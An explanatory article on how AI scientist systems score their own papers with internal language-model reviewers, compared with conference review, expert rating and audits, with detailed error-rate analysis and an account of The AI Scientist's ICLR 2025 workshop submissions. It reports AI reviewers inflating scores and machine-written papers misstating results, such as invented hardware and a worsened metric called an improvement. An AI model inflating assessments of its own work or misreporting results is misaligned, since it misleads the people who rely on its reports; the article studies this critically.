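# Scores that AI scientist systems give their own work, compared with outside evaluation

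## What an internal reviewer score is and what it is compared with

An AI scientist system is software, built on language models, that does research from idea to written paper with little or no human work. Many of these systems also grade their papers using an internal reviewer, a language-model component that reads the paper and fills in a review form like the ones scientific conferences give to human referees. Developers quote the resulting score, such as "6 out of 10".

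A score of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing who gave it, on what scale, and for what purpose. It may come from the system's own reviewer or from three outside reviewers at a conference. On one ten-point form a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, and on another it is two steps above. The developers may also have wanted the score only for choosing between drafts, and a score can rank drafts well even if its level means almost nothing to an outsider.

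### The stages of a system, and the scores along the way

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities that works in four phases. First, a language model builds an archive of research ideas in a field that the user names, searches the literature, and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work. Second, the system writes code and runs experiments. Its more open-ended version does this with a tree search, which tries many variants of an experiment, extends the promising ones, and carries the best into the next round. Third, the system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots and adds citations. Fourth, the Automated Reviewer reads the finished PDF and returns scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a verdict of accept or reject. It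 runs five separate reviews, and then a language model acting as area chair (the senior referee who weighs a paper's reviews at a conference) combines them into one verdict.

Machine judgement enters well before that last phase, and it has three uses. One is as a filter. In the version of The AI Scientist that starts from human-written code, the model scores each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In the tree search, a language model picks which experiments to extend, and at the end of each round another one keeps a single branch and abandons the rest. Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for papers with AI models as first authors, also used three language-model reviewers to filter its 253 complete submissions. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that only the 79 papers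 that averaged 4.0 or more on a six-point scale went on to human experts. The organisers, not the authors' systems, ran these reviewers, so they were not strictly internal, but they served the same purpose.

The system can also use an internal reviewer's score to guide revision. In The AI Scientist, a model that can read images criticises each plot. If it finds a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system marks the experiment as faulty and keeps the criticism for its next attempts. This feedback is mostly words, but like a score it steers the work toward what the model rates well. A reviewer is in-loop if the system uses its scores to choose or revise the work, and held-out if the system has no access to its scores while producing the work.

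The last use of an internal reviewer score is to support published claims about quality. Yamada and colleagues plot the Automated Reviewer's scores against the release dates of the underlying models, and conclude that newer models write better papers. They also say that recent models produce papers that "approach borderline acceptability for machine learning conference workshops". This claim also relies on the Automated Reviewer, which they had first checked against past human decisions. A score used to filter drafts only has to rank the better draft above the worse one, but a claim about borderline acceptability also needs the level of the score to be right.

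### What each outside yardstick can see

External evaluation is any judgement from outside the system, and its kinds differ considerably in what they can detect. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below them, and human judgement, weak signals and model opinion at the bottom. Peer review is human judgement and the internal reviewer's score is a model's opinion, so both belong to the weakest group. Both assess the same document, and both may miss what it leaves out.

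**Workshop review** is the lightest form of peer review. Workshops are side events of a conference, each with its own topic and a lower bar for acceptance. Sakana's team submitted three machine-written papers to a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the average threshold for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. Under the reviewer guidelines for the workshop's 2026 edition, referees consider whether the writing is clear and whether the paper makes a reasonable argument on the workshop's theme, so a paper can score well partly because it fits the theme.

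**Main-conference review** goes deeper. The 2026 ICLR guide asks referees to judge whether a paper supports its claims, whether its results are correct and rigorous, and whether it adds knowledge of value to the community. Referees need not read the supplementary material, so they can do the job properly without opening the code. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023, *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*) compared ICLR 2022 scores from before and after authors replied to their referees, and found that 43.59 per cent of papers had gained. Studies of peer review often use the final score. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), for instance, defines a paper's rating as the unweighted mean of its referees' scores after the discussion. An internal reviewer normally scores a paper that nobody has defended, so it is fairer to compare its score with the referees' scores from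 before the reply.

Even the acceptance rate, the usual measure of a conference's selectivity, depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR reports 27.4 per cent for 2026, or 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 valid submissions. Excluding papers that authors withdrew or organisers rejected without review, the rate is 38.9 per cent. AI may also have written some of the reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, has put ICLR 2026 reviews online with a label on each, and several are labelled "Fully AI-generated". Such detectors make mistakes, but assuming that conference scores come from humans is less safe than it was a few years ago.

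**Expert rating** means that a specialist scores the work outside the competition for places at a venue. This allows a more controlled comparison, because the organiser can give people and machines the same form. At Agents4Science, the experts used the same guidelines as the language-model reviewers and did not see their reviews. But only one expert rated each paper, and the experts read only the 79 papers that the language-model reviewers had already passed, so they could not tell whether those reviewers were wrong about the other 174.

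**A laboratory test** can be used when a system proposes something physical, such as a compound or a drug target. Its main advantage is that good writing cannot change the result, but the result still needs interpretation. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Its identification of some of them later drew criticism.

**An audit** checks the code, data, logs and citations behind a paper, beyond reading the paper itself. It can reveal that the code never produced a reported number, which a referee with only the PDF would probably miss. Agents4Science's public *Paper Submissions* list shows the result of an automated codebase audit beside each paper's AI reviewer scores, rather than combining them into a single grade. An audit requires access to the underlying files. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined,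 83 per cent release code, but only 38 per cent release the execution traces or the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

### The review form

The Automated Reviewer follows the review form of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022) define its scores. Soundness covers the technical claims and methods and whether the evidence supports the central claims. Presentation covers the writing and how well the paper places itself among earlier work. Contribution covers the importance of the questions and the originality and value of the results. Referees mark each of these from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), then give an overall score from 1 to 10 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The confidence score describes the referee, and a 5 means that the referee knows the related work very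 well and has checked the mathematics carefully. A 5 from a language model does not show that any checking was done.

The overall score is a separate judgement, not an average of the component marks. For example, two referees of an ICLR 2026 submission in the Pangram collection, on a method for training generative models, gave identical marks for soundness (3), presentation (4), contribution (3) and confidence (4). One of them rated the paper 6, marginally above the acceptance threshold, and the other rated it 4, marginally below. The remaining two referees rated it 2 and 4.

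The labels, or anchors, attached to each score also vary by venue and year. Huang and colleagues record the labels ICLR used in 2022. In 2026 ICLR moved to a scale of even numbers. Agents4Science took its review form from NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), which had cut the overall scale from ten points to six.

| Score | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2022 | ICLR 2026 | Agents4Science 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
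| 10 | award quality | strong accept | highest mark | – |
| 9 | very strong accept | – | – | – |
| 8 | strong accept | accept, good paper | accept, good paper | – |
| 7 | accept | – | – | – |
| 6 | weak accept | marginally above threshold | marginally above threshold | strong accept (highest mark) |
| 5 | borderline accept | marginally below threshold | – | accept |
| 4 | borderline reject | – | marginally below threshold | borderline accept |
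| 3 | reject | reject, not good enough | – | borderline reject |
| 2 | strong reject | – | reject | reject |
| 1 | very strong reject | strong reject | – | strong reject |
| 0 | – | – | lowest mark | – |

A 6 is the highest possible score at Agents4Science but only a cautious recommendation to accept everywhere else. A 5 leans toward acceptance on the NeurIPS 2022 form and toward rejection on the ICLR 2022 form. Knowing that a paper went to "ICLR" is not enough to interpret its score, because the workshop that reviewed Sakana's papers gave a 7, which does not appear in either ICLR column in the table.

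It is better to match scores on different scales by their labels than to convert them by arithmetic, and better still to have people and the internal reviewer fill in the same form. If the six-point scale is stretched evenly over the ten-point one, so that 1 stays 1 and 6 becomes 10, the line between reject and accept moves from 3.5 to 5.5. On the NeurIPS 2022 form that line lies at 4.5. Every paper near the line therefore gains about a full point, and a borderline accept becomes 6.4, which is above a weak accept on the NeurIPS form. The conversion alone would make a reviewer look generous.

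Within one conference, too, a score has to be read against what usually happens to papers with that score. At ICLR, a paper with an average of 6 has roughly an even chance of acceptance. *Paper Copilot* (2025), a study of several years of conference records, found that most papers below about 6.0 are rejected and that the borderline band runs from 5.6 to 6.6. The score at which a paper has an even chance also varies by subject, according to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), which estimated it for 278 research topics at ICLR.

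Small differences in the average score matter a lot because many papers sit close to the acceptance line. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as a conference that accepts the papers with the highest averages. In that model, moving one randomly chosen referee's score by one level (two points) would flip the decision for about 30 per cent of submissions. ICLR papers had about four referees each that year, so this shifts the average by about half a point. An internal reviewer that scores two points too high is off by four times as much.

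### Score gap, severity and discrimination

The score gap is the internal score minus the external score for the same work on the same scale. A positive gap means that the internal reviewer scored the work higher than the outside judges did, and a negative gap means that it scored the work lower. Inflation is a positive average gap over many works, so a positive gap on a single work does not establish it.

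A reviewer's severity and discrimination both affect the gaps between its scores and outside scores. Severity is how high or low a reviewer scores overall, regardless of the quality of the work. Discrimination is how well a reviewer ranks better work above worse work, regardless of its severity. In an invented example that shows the difference, two internal reviewers, X and Y, grade five papers, A to E, which also have average human scores on the NeurIPS 2022 scale.

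| Paper | People | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Reviewer X scores every paper two points higher than the human reviewers do but ranks the papers in the same order. Reviewer Y's average score equals the human average, so its average gap is zero, but its ranking is no better than chance because it puts the better paper ahead in only five of the ten possible pairs among the five papers.

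"Inflation" describes X well but does not describe Y. X's scores would do harm in a published claim because they make borderline papers look like solid accepts. With 5 as the pass mark, X also accepts both of the papers that people reject, which gives it a false positive rate (the share of papers rejected by people that the internal reviewer would accept) of 100 per cent. X is still a perfect filter for finding the best paper, E, and its two-point inflation can be subtracted once someone has measured it. Y's average score would be accurate in a published claim, but Y used as a filter would send forward B, the second-worst of the five papers, an error that subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct.

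Some common summary statistics hide the difference. The mean absolute difference, which is the average distance between the two scores with the sign ignored, is 2.0 for X and 1.6 for Y, so Y is closer to the human scores even though it cannot tell good papers from bad. Correlation does not detect a constant offset, because adding the same number of points to all of a reviewer's scores leaves their correlation with the human scores unchanged.

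AI reviewers can differ widely in severity even when they have the same instructions. The organisers of Agents4Science gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt and the same papers, and Bianchi and colleagues report average scores of 2.30, 3.0 and 4.23. The highest and lowest averages are nearly two points apart on a scale that spans five points, and only Gemini's average was above the conference's cut-off of 4.0. The organisers had refined the prompt on past ICLR papers to increase the correlation with human scores. That can improve how a reviewer ranks papers, but it does not correct a reviewer's severity, which probably helps to explain the gap.

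## Checking an internal reviewer against past human decisions

Developers can test an internal reviewer cheaply on papers that people have already judged. ICLR publishes its submissions and decisions, so a developer can run the reviewer on several hundred old papers and count how often its verdict matches the real one. The team behind The AI Scientist did this in 2024 and again, with a newer model and more papers, for the version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Both times, the team concluded that its reviewer was about as good as human reviewers. But the 2026 reviewer makes different mistakes from human reviewers, and its mistakes are more harmful to someone reading a favourable score.

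### How the Automated Reviewer reaches a verdict

The 2026 reviewer runs on o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI. A software library extracts the raw text from the paper's PDF, so the model gets the words and numbers but not the figures. The prompt describes the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine-learning venue, then gives the NeurIPS form and its guidelines, followed by the paper.

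The model fills in the form five times with the same prompt. The reviews differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Pooling the five reviews reduces the effect of that randomness but doesn't correct a bias they all share.

In the last step, o4-mini acts as area chair, with instructions to be "critical and cautious", find a consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. It writes a final review in the same format as the others. The prompt that Yamada and colleagues print for this step contains the five reviews and the guidelines but not the paper. If the model receives nothing else, it cannot catch an error that all five reviews missed.

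The reviewer does not search the literature, so it judges a paper's originality from what o4-mini learned in training. It also does not read the code or experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues say they left these out on purpose, because human referees also tend to judge only the finished paper.

### The human baseline

Saying that a reviewer is "as good as people" requires knowing how well people agree with each other. The developers take their figure for this from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021. The organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, each with its own referees and area chairs, and neither committee knew about the duplication. Yamada and colleagues treat one committee's decisions as the truth and grade the other against them. They exclude withdrawn papers, which leaves 764.

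| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 99 | 96 |
| Second committee rejected | 107 | 462 |

The first committee accepted 206 papers (99 + 107), and the second committee also accepted 99 of them. The second committee's sensitivity, the share of good papers that it recognises, is 99/206, or 0.481. The first committee rejected 558 papers (96 + 462), and the second also rejected 462 of them, which gives a specificity of 462/558, or 0.828. The false positive rate is 96/558, or 0.172.

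Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.654. Yamada and colleagues report it as 0.66, perhaps because they computed it by randomly discarding rejected papers until the two groups were equal in size. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the human ones, is higher at 561/764, or 0.73, but it is less informative because a committee that rejected every paper would also have scored 0.73. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

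The baseline is low. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of these cases (50.6 per cent) the other committee had rejected the paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same figure, along with 49.5 per cent for a similar NeurIPS experiment in 2014, and calls agreement with human verdicts a fragile benchmark for this reason. An AI reviewer that matches this baseline agrees with one committee about as often as another committee would, which is a real achievement but leaves room for many errors.

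### What parity leaves out

Yamada and colleagues ran their reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. The decisions on those papers might have been in o4-mini's training data, so they added a second set of papers from 2025, after that data ended.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
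| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The reviewer's balanced accuracy equals or slightly exceeds the human committee's. It fell by three points on the newer papers, which suggests that memorised decisions helped only a little. A statistical test on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers found no significant difference from the human committee in either period. The developers conclude that the reviewer can "replicate the collective judgment of human reviewers with high fidelity".

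The last two rows do not fit that description. The human committee turned down about half of the papers that its counterpart accepted (the false negative rate) and let through about one in six of those that its counterpart rejected. The Automated Reviewer turned down only one in six of the papers that ICLR accepted but let through about half of those that ICLR rejected. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a judge classifies correctly, so a strict judge and a lenient judge can get the same result. ICLR accepted 35 per cent of the papers in the older set, and the error rates imply that the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about 58 per cent. For the 2025 papers, the figures are 44 and about 66 per cent. The two human committees accepted almost the same number of papers, 206 and 195.

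The higher F1 score is weaker evidence than it seems because F1 rises when the pool contains more good papers, even if the judge is no better. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance. A reviewer that accepted every paper would get an F1 of 0.52 on the older ICLR set and 0.61 on the 2025 set, both above the human committee's 0.49. If the committee had kept its error rates on pools with ICLR's acceptance rates, its F1 would have been about 0.53 and 0.57. The automated reviewer would still lead by about 0.09 and 0.10, compared with the published gaps of 0.13 and 0.17. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of papers differ and that this could explain the result.

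AUC normally measures how well a reviewer's scores rank good papers above bad ones. The reported AUC figures (0.69 and 0.65 for the reviewer, 0.65 for people) equal the average of sensitivity and specificity in every row, as AUC does when it is computed from yes-or-no decisions. They therefore give no separate evidence about how well the 1-to-10 scores rank papers, which someone would need in order to use the scores as a filter.

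### How many papers it wrongly accepts

The following table applies a false positive rate to two pools of 100 papers each. A paper "deserves" acceptance if a human committee would accept it. In the first pool 35 papers deserve acceptance, the same share as in the ICLR set from 2017 to 2024. In the second pool only 10 do.

| Pool | Reviewer | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share of accepted papers that deserve it |
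|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 deserve it | Automated Reviewer, rate 0.45 | 29 | 29 | 50% |
| 35 deserve it | Automated Reviewer, rate 0.52 | 29 | 34 | 46% |
| 35 deserve it | Human committee, rate 0.17 | 17 | 11 | 60% |
| 10 deserve it | Automated Reviewer, rate 0.45 | 8 | 41 | 17% |
| 10 deserve it | Automated Reviewer, rate 0.52 | 8 | 47 | 15% |
| 10 deserve it | Human committee, rate 0.17 | 5 | 15 | 24% |

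The number of wrongly accepted papers is the number of undeserving papers multiplied by the false positive rate, which gives about 29 in the first pool (65 × 0.45) and about 41 in the second (90 × 0.45). An acceptance from the Automated Reviewer is therefore right half the time in the first pool but only about one time in six in the second, because the same error rate applies to more bad papers.

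The second pool probably better represents what an AI scientist system produces, but it may overstate the quality of that work. The developers thought that none of the three papers they chose for the ICLR workshop would meet the standard of the main conference.

The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. In the pool with 10 good papers, it rejects about 51 papers, and fewer than 2 of those deserve acceptance. It therefore works reasonably well for discarding weak papers but much less well for certifying strong ones. Developers who publish an internal score usually want it to show that a paper is strong.

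### Severity depends on the model and the prompt

The 2024 reviewer had the opposite problem and was harsher than people. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) built it on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and tested it on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. The best version revised its own review over five rounds, saw one example of a human review, and combined five reviews through a simulated area chair. When the researchers used GPT-4o's own accept-or-reject verdicts, with the example review in the prompt, it wrongly accepted only 4 per cent of the rejected papers but turned down 76 per cent of the accepted ones.

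The researchers then ignored the verdicts and accepted every paper that scored 6 or more, roughly the average score of an accepted paper. The false positive rate rose from 0.04 to 0.31, the false negative rate fell from 0.76 to 0.39, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.65, matching the human baseline. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too lenient, accepting 95 per cent of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Lu and colleagues had to raise its pass mark to 8 to get usable results, and they attributed its leniency to a "persistent over-optimism bias".

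For the 2026 version the developers compared models and prompts directly.

| Reviewer (2026 tests) | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini, told to accept when unsure | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
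| o4-mini, told to reject when unsure | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| o4-mini, five reviews and an area chair | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

The false positive rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.74 across four models on the same task, and from 0.18 to 0.88 when one model was given slightly different instructions. The small differences in the table are within the margins of error of around 0.10, but these ranges are far larger. An internal reviewer's severity therefore depends mostly on the developer's choices, and its "accept" means little unless the developer also reports the model, the prompt and the pass mark.

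The strict instruction deserves more attention than it got. It brought o4-mini's false positive rate down to 0.18, almost the same as the human committee's 0.17, with a false negative rate of 0.41, better than the committee's 0.52. Yamada and colleagues say that neither instruction gave a meaningful improvement, which is true of balanced accuracy, but the strict one more than halved the number of false acceptances. They chose the standard prompt with five reviews, which had the best balanced accuracy. They don't report testing the strict instruction with five reviews, which might have kept the advantages of both.

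The chosen configuration scored 0.77 in these comparisons but 0.69 on the 1,000 papers. Some drop is normal when a developer picks the best of a dozen variants by their scores on a limited sample, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

Lu and colleagues also compared scores before applying any pass mark. Their automated reviewer's score correlated at 0.18 with the average score from a paper's human referees, while the scores of two human referees of the same paper correlated at 0.14. They took this to mean that the automated reviewer aligned better with the average referee than individual referees align with one another. But averaging reduces noise, so almost any sensible predictor will correlate better with the average than with one referee's score. A fair test would also measure how well a single human referee's score correlates with the average of the others.

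### AI and human scores at ICLR 2026

Newer models are still lenient reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026, using ICLR's own scale and labels. Their prompt, adapted from the one at Agents4Science, told the models to keep "incredibly high standards" and to reject a bad paper when unsure.

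GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, while the human referees averaged 4.3 before any discussion with the authors. The acceptance threshold on that scale lies between 4 and 6, so the models' scores moved the typical submission from below the threshold to above it. The scores were inflated even though the prompt told the models to be strict, so the strict instruction that worked for o4-mini in one test cannot be relied on to work for another model.

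Across both models, AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.15. Two human referees' scores correlated at 0.14 in the same sample and at 0.18 across the whole conference. In this small sample, an AI score therefore predicted a referee's score about as well as another referee's score did. The correlation with human scores was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers could not distinguish the latter from zero. They warn against reading much into correlations from 60 papers. On this evidence, the AI reviewers' clearest fault is their severity, since they distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones about as poorly as individual human referees do.

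The same researchers found that AI scores predict acceptance decisions less well than human scores. They took 8,015 real submissions that had at least one human-written review and at least one that Pangram's detector had labelled as fully AI-generated, and averaged the human and AI scores separately for each submission. The AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.82 for the human averages and 0.71 for the AI averages.

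This comparison probably overstates the difference. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and only 21 per cent of all reviews carried the AI label, so the human average for a typical paper would have drawn on more reviews and been less noisy. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, which would make those reviews poorer predictors of the outcome whatever their quality. Referees who have a model write the text may still choose the score themselves. The 0.71 is therefore weaker evidence of how a language model would score papers than the 60-paper experiment is, though the experiment is much smaller.

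### Experts who prefer the machine's criticism

Agreement on scores does not show whether the comments in a review are good, so Kim and colleagues examined individual comments. In their study, 45 scientists in physics, biology and health spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites, which were blocked. The scientists judged first whether a criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

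All three models were wrong more often than the human referee whom the scientists rated best on each paper. That referee's criticisms were correct 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, 83.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9 per cent for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But the models' correct criticisms were more often important. For GPT-5.2, 60.0 per cent of criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best referee. The other two models matched the best referee on this measure, and all three models scored higher than the worst referee. About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human referee had made, and the scientists judged 82 per cent of those to be correct.

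These are strong results, with several qualifications:

- The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and set no limit for people, whose reviews contained about nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard this as a stricter bar for the AI. It might equally have helped, because a reviewer with five slots has reason to leave out the trivial points. In absolute numbers the best human referees received 544 ratings that passed all three tests, and GPT-5.2 received 259.
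- The scientists had to say which AI reviewers matched the human ones, so at least by that stage they knew which reviews came from machines. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its importance only 60 per cent of the time.
- All 82 papers were eventually published. The study cannot show whether an AI reviewer would have recognised a paper that deserved rejection.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before journal submission, and 88 per cent of authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a prompt written for it and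 web access. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared each AI review with its human counterpart. The paper reports that the AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion by wide margins, with no invented sources and about a third of the human rate of incorrect claims.

An AI judged the AI reviews, and King and Worthington acknowledge that language models can prefer text written by other models and give good marks to fluent but generic reviews. To test for this, they used a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, and had former journal editors judge a sample of pairs. The editors also preferred the AI reviews. These precautions address much of the concern, although most of the comparisons still depend on GPT-5.5. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved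 after revision.

Their finding on errors conflicts with the one from the *Nature* papers, where the models were wrong more often than the best referees. The difference could come from a newer model, the different fields, or how each team decided that a claim was incorrect. Other comparisons have also given mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know the source of each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Baumann and colleagues report that survey participants at the AAAI 2026 conference preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but found them more likely to overstate minor issues and contain technical errors.

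### Good criticism is not a calibrated score

Even if AI reviewers are good at finding real problems in papers, their scores may not be reliable. To score a paper, a reviewer must also decide how much its problems matter together and judge the paper against a particular venue's standard. Nearly every paper has real faults, including those that conferences accept, so a correct list of faults does not determine a score.

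The tests on o4-mini show that a model's ability to find flaws is only loosely connected to its threshold for accepting a paper. With the same model and papers, a short instruction about what to do when unsure moved the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.88 or 0.18, depending on the instruction. This probably changed the threshold, not how well o4-mini could spot a missing comparison or a weak argument. Similarly, a model can be too critical in its comments and too generous in its score. The scientists who read the reviews of the *Nature* papers complained that AI reviewers made too much of minor issues, while at ICLR 2026 AI reviewers scored papers two to three points higher than people did.

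The study designs also separate the usefulness of a reviewer's comments from the accuracy of its scores. rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal, so comparing their reviews with an AI's compares the advice each gives. Kim and colleagues rated criticisms, not verdicts, and argue that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while finding entirely different problems. This work is therefore not evidence that an internal "6 out of 10" can be trusted. Correcting a reviewer's severity would not make its comments more useful either.

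### From human papers to machine-written ones

A reviewer that is well calibrated on the ICLR test may still misjudge papers written by an AI scientist system. The test used papers that people submitted to one machine-learning conference. In these papers, clear writing, full tables and a thorough related-work section tend to accompany careful research, because all of them take effort. A reviewer that reads only the text can therefore do reasonably well by relying on these features. A language model can produce them whether or not the experiments were any good, so they are probably a less reliable guide to quality in machine-written papers.

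One paper from the 2024 system shows the difficulty. It proposed improving diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, by processing the input at two scales. Lu and colleagues found that a layer meant to enlarge the input did not effectively do so, because the next part of the network used only two of its outputs. The paper also named the wrong type of graphics processor, though the system could not have known which type it was using. It described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better on that measure.

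The automated reviewer gave this paper 3 out of 4 for soundness and 5 overall, and rejected it. It listed as weaknesses the high computing cost, the small range of datasets, the thin theoretical justification, some unclear passages and missing tests of individual design choices. Most of these criticisms are fair, and they could apply to many human papers. The rejection was reasonable, but the listed weaknesses did not include the most important errors, which were the faulty layer, the invented hardware and the mislabelled result. Lu and colleagues say that the review only partly captured the paper's shortcomings, mainly through a question about the enlarging step.

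A human referee might have missed some of those errors too, but they may be more common in machine-written work. Yamada and colleagues list wrong implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the common failures of their newer system, and a reviewer without access to the code or the literature would have difficulty finding either. An error rate measured on human papers accounts for hidden faults only at the rate they usually occur in those papers.

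An internal reviewer can also be used for a different venue from the one it was checked against. Under its standard prompt, the Automated Reviewer put all three workshop submissions below the conference's acceptance bar, and it placed one above the workshop's bar only after the developers adjusted the prompt. To measure the false positive rate on machine-written papers, a developer would have to compare the reviewer's verdicts with human decisions on many such papers, good and bad, and three submissions are far too few.

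## The AI Scientist papers submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop

Early in 2025 the developers of The AI Scientist submitted three papers written by the system to an ICLR workshop, where referees reviewed them alongside papers by people. The developers also reviewed the three papers themselves, checked their code, and ran the Automated Reviewer on them. The sample is tiny, but it allows a direct comparison between the Automated Reviewer and human referees on machine-written papers, which the tests on past ICLR submissions could not provide.

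### The agreement with the organisers

The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invited papers on the limits of deep learning in practice, including ideas that had not worked. In Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the developers say they picked it for its broad scope and argue that science needs a place to publish negative results. The theme also made the task easier, because a system could write a suitable paper even if its experiment failed.

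ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. After talking to the organisers, the developers submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the referees. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. It told its referees that some submissions came from AI systems but not which ones, and it let them opt out of reviewing any paper that might be machine-written. The developers committed in advance to withdraw all three papers after the reviews, whatever the scores, because researchers had not yet agreed on rules for publishing such work.

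These arrangements could have raised or lowered the scores. A referee who suspects that a machine wrote a paper may mark it down. But any referees who opted out were probably the most sceptical, which would have left a friendlier group. Yamada and colleagues do not report how many opted out.

The workshop had no rebuttal stage, so its scores are easier than a conference's final scores to compare with those of an internal reviewer.

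### How people chose the three papers

The system wrote each paper without human edits, from the hypothesis to the references, but people decided which papers reached the workshop. The three they sent were:

- **Compositional regularisation.** This paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a neural network solve new arithmetic expressions made of familiar parts, and reported that it does not.
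- **Label noise.** This paper asked how wrong labels in the training data affect an image classifier's confidence, and in particular whether that confidence still matches its accuracy.
- **Pest detection.** This paper looked at why models that recognise crop pests in controlled conditions do worse on farms.

For each paper, Yamada and colleagues report how many items the developers had to choose from, and at every stage the developers kept one.

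| Paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The system generated 161 ideas, people picked three of them, and the system wrote 37 papers on those three. The developers submitted about one in twelve of the papers, and the compositional regularisation paper was one of 24 versions.

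The developers filtered the system's work in three steps. They first checked whether each idea fitted the workshop's call for papers and whether current language models could realistically carry it out. They then dropped experiments if the code failed, if the design did not match the hypothesis, or if the early stages produced no successful run. Finally, they inspected the drafts for broken citations, missing figures, excess length, unclear legends, and figures repeated in the main text and the appendix.

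The pest paper needed more help from the developers. The workshop encouraged work on real applications, so they changed the prompt to steer the system toward fields such as agriculture, finance and public health. The system could not reliably fetch real-world data by itself, so the developers downloaded a set of crop photographs and cut it to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments.

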